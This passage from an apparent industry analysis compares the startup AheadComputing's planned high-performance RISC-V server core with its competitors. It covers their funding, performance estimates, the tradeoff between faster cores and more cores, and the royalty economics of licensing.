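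Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their processors only in machines that customers rent. Using their own processors saves them the margin they would otherwise pay to Intel or AMD. All three license their cores from Arm, so they already buy the kind of product AheadComputing wants to offer.

Independent results for single cores cover only some of these chips. In the earlier calculation from Lin and colleagues' SPEC results, Graviton4 was level with a 2023 Intel Xeon, so a licensed core can be competitive. The team didn't test Venice, Vera or the AGI CPU, and the makers' own claims often describe whole chips. At Turin's launch, for example, AMD claimed that its 192-core model had up to 2.7 times the performance of the competition. A lead like that can come mostly from having more cores.

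### Other RISC-V companies

Several startups are trying to bring fast RISC-V cores to data centers, and those below are further along than AheadComputing. The funding figures for Akeana and NextSilicon date from 2024 and 2025, so both may have raised more since.

| Company | Funding | Stage | Published performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AheadComputing | $53 million | Core in development, no known tape-out | None |
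| Akeana | More than $100 million | Licenses cores; test chip taped out in December 2025 | None for the test chip; xpu.pub rates its 5300 core close to Arm's Neoverse V3 |
| NextSilicon | About $300 million | Test chip with customers; 64- and 128-core processors due in early 2028 | Company estimate of 2.6 per GHz on SPEC's 2017 integer test |
| Tenstorrent | About $2.2 billion in its last two rounds | Licenses cores and sells AI servers | xpu.pub rates its Ascalon X core close to Neoverse V3 |

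Tenstorrent has by far the most money. It raised $1.5 billion in October 2026, after raising more than $693 million in December 2024 (Harold, 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion*). Its valuation rose from about $2.7 billion after the earlier round to $6.2 billion after the later one, but the second figure includes the $1.5 billion of new money. Without that money, the company was valued at about $4.7 billion, roughly 75 percent more than after the previous round.

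Tenstorrent will spend only part of the new money on CPUs. It plans to develop the cores it licenses, make its Galaxy AI servers in volume and expand abroad. It names LG Electronics, Samsung and BOS Semiconductors among the customers for its AI and RISC-V designs but doesn't say which of them chose the CPU. Harold also lists Cadence's venture arm among the investors. Cadence and Tenstorrent are two of AheadComputing's four partners, and both now have a direct interest in a competing core.

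Akeana's business is the most similar to AheadComputing's, because it also licenses cores. The out-of-order cores in its Alpine test chip are the entry-level model of its fastest series, and each has a fairly small 256-kilobyte second-level cache. Measurements of Alpine will therefore show whether Akeana's technology works in silicon, but not how fast its best core is. Akeana presents the chip mainly as a machine for preparing RISC-V software, and offers to make more test chips with faster cores if customers want to share the work.

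NextSilicon makes almost the same argument as AheadComputing. Its Arbel core began as part of Maverick-2, a chip for AI and scientific computing, where it runs code that the rest of the chip can't run in parallel. NextSilicon says that coding agents are "fundamentally serial" and that no earlier RISC-V processor was designed mainly for maximum single-thread speed. It has disclosed much more than AheadComputing about how it plans to reach that speed. Arbel is ten-wide and has a 480-entry reorder buffer, compared with 768 entries in Arm's Cortex-X925.

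Arbel's performance figures are estimates for a processor that doesn't exist yet. It is supposed to run at 3.4 GHz, compared with 2.5 GHz for the test chip. At 2.6 points per GHz, it would score about 8.8 on SPEC's 2017 integer test. Those scores can't be compared with SPEC CPU 2026 scores, and most RISC-V companies still quote results from the 2006 version. xpu.pub converted the estimate to about 24 points per GHz on the 2006 scale, close to Neoverse V3, Ascalon X and Akeana's 5300. If the AGI CPU matches Arbel per GHz, its 3.7 GHz peak would make each core about 9 percent faster than Arbel's, and it should be available a year earlier.

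These estimates are useful mainly as a lower bound on the performance AheadComputing needs. Three RISC-V companies already have, or soon expect to have, cores near the level of Arm's current server designs. Customers would have little reason to choose a fourth core at that level, so AheadComputing's has to outperform all three by a wide margin.

Tendrils Compute wants to replace the conventional CPU model. It raised $30 million in November 2026, the same amount as AheadComputing's second round. AheadComputing's plan is more cautious, since a conventional core can run the RISC-V software that other companies are already preparing.

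### Faster cores or more of them

Competitors are pursuing both faster cores and more of them, but the largest server CPU suppliers have mostly added cores. AMD raised its maximum from 192 cores in Turin to 256 in Venice, and Amazon doubled its core count from Graviton4 to Graviton5. NVIDIA added fewer, going from 72 in Grace to 88 in Vera. NextSilicon's chief executive, Elad Raz, argues for CPUs with "fewer, stronger cores," yet the company has announced a 128-core version of Arbel as well as the 64-core one.

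NextSilicon appears willing to use far more power per core than Arm. Its 64-core Arbel is rated at 250 watts, or 3.9 watts per core, while Arm's AGI CPU is rated at 300 watts, or 2.2 watts per core. The comparison is rough because these totals include caches and connections to memory, and the two chips may use different manufacturing processes.

AMD offers a choice between more cores and faster cores within a single generation. Its 192-core Turin chip uses a compact version of the Zen 5 core that reaches 3.7 GHz, while the 64-core EPYC 9575F reaches 5 GHz. Based on clock speed alone, a single program could run up to 35 percent faster on the 9575F. The 192-core chip would have about 2.2 times as many clock cycles per second in total if all cores could run at top speed. They can't, because the chip would overheat, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the tradeoff.

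This split roughly matches the measurements of agent workloads, in which a single agent gained most from a faster core and a machine full of agents gained most from more cores. Cloud companies run the second kind of machine. Su told analysts that they had added EPYC capacity for agents, which she called "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud." She has an obvious interest in that being true, and AMD's results don't show how many customers bought the 64-core chip and how many the 192-core one, so it's impossible to tell how much customers pay for speed per core.

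AheadComputing could also sell to makers of many-core chips, since a designer can put any number of licensed cores on a chip. But Pollack's rule suggests that a core 1.5 times as fast would take up 2.25 times the area, so fewer than half as many would fit in the same space. The company would then need to offer a smaller version of its core as well, as AMD does, and pay to design and verify it.

### What a late entrant could win

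AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are unlikely customers for AheadComputing because they design their own cores. NextSilicon might have been a customer, but it designed its own core because, according to xpu.pub, a licensed one would have needed extensive changes to work with its accelerator. Other AI chip makers can buy a finished CPU from AMD, as OpenAI did.

That leaves the cloud companies that license Arm cores as the best match. They have their own chip design teams, buy in large numbers and control much of their software. Arm now competes with them to some extent by selling its own processor. A credible alternative could help them negotiate lower fees with Arm even if they never switched, but AheadComputing would earn nothing from that unless one of them at least paid for access to its design.

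The timing is poor, however, because in xpu.pub's view the spread of Arm chips among hyperscalers has cooled interest in RISC-V just as more companies have started to develop server-class RISC-V cores. Several of these companies license their designs, but they have named few customers. Tenstorrent's named customers include makers of consumer electronics and automotive chips. For these products, cost and power use often matter more than having the fastest core. Toyota Ventures' investment might help AheadComputing find customers in those markets, although Toyota Ventures is a carmaker's investment arm and doesn't buy chips itself.

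Competitors will also improve their CPUs while AheadComputing finishes its design. AMD raised IPC by 39 percent in about three years between 2017 and 2020. If the leading cores improved by that much before 2029, a core 1.5 times as fast as today's best would be only 8 percent ahead when it reached the market. Progress may well be slower this time, as Apple's recent cores suggest, which would leave AheadComputing with a larger lead. The company therefore has to design a core that can beat those of 2029 or 2030, whose speed it can only guess.

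AheadComputing wouldn't need a large share of the market to support itself. Intel's data center revenue divided by its estimated shipments comes to about $1,360 per chip, which is a little higher than the actual average price because the segment also sells other products. At a price of $1,000 and the hypothetical 2 percent royalty used earlier, AheadComputing would receive $20 per chip. Covering a yearly payroll of $30 million from royalties alone would take 1.5 million chips a year, or almost 5 percent of what Intel and AMD now ship. One large cloud company could order that many over a few years, but a handful of smaller customers probably couldn't.
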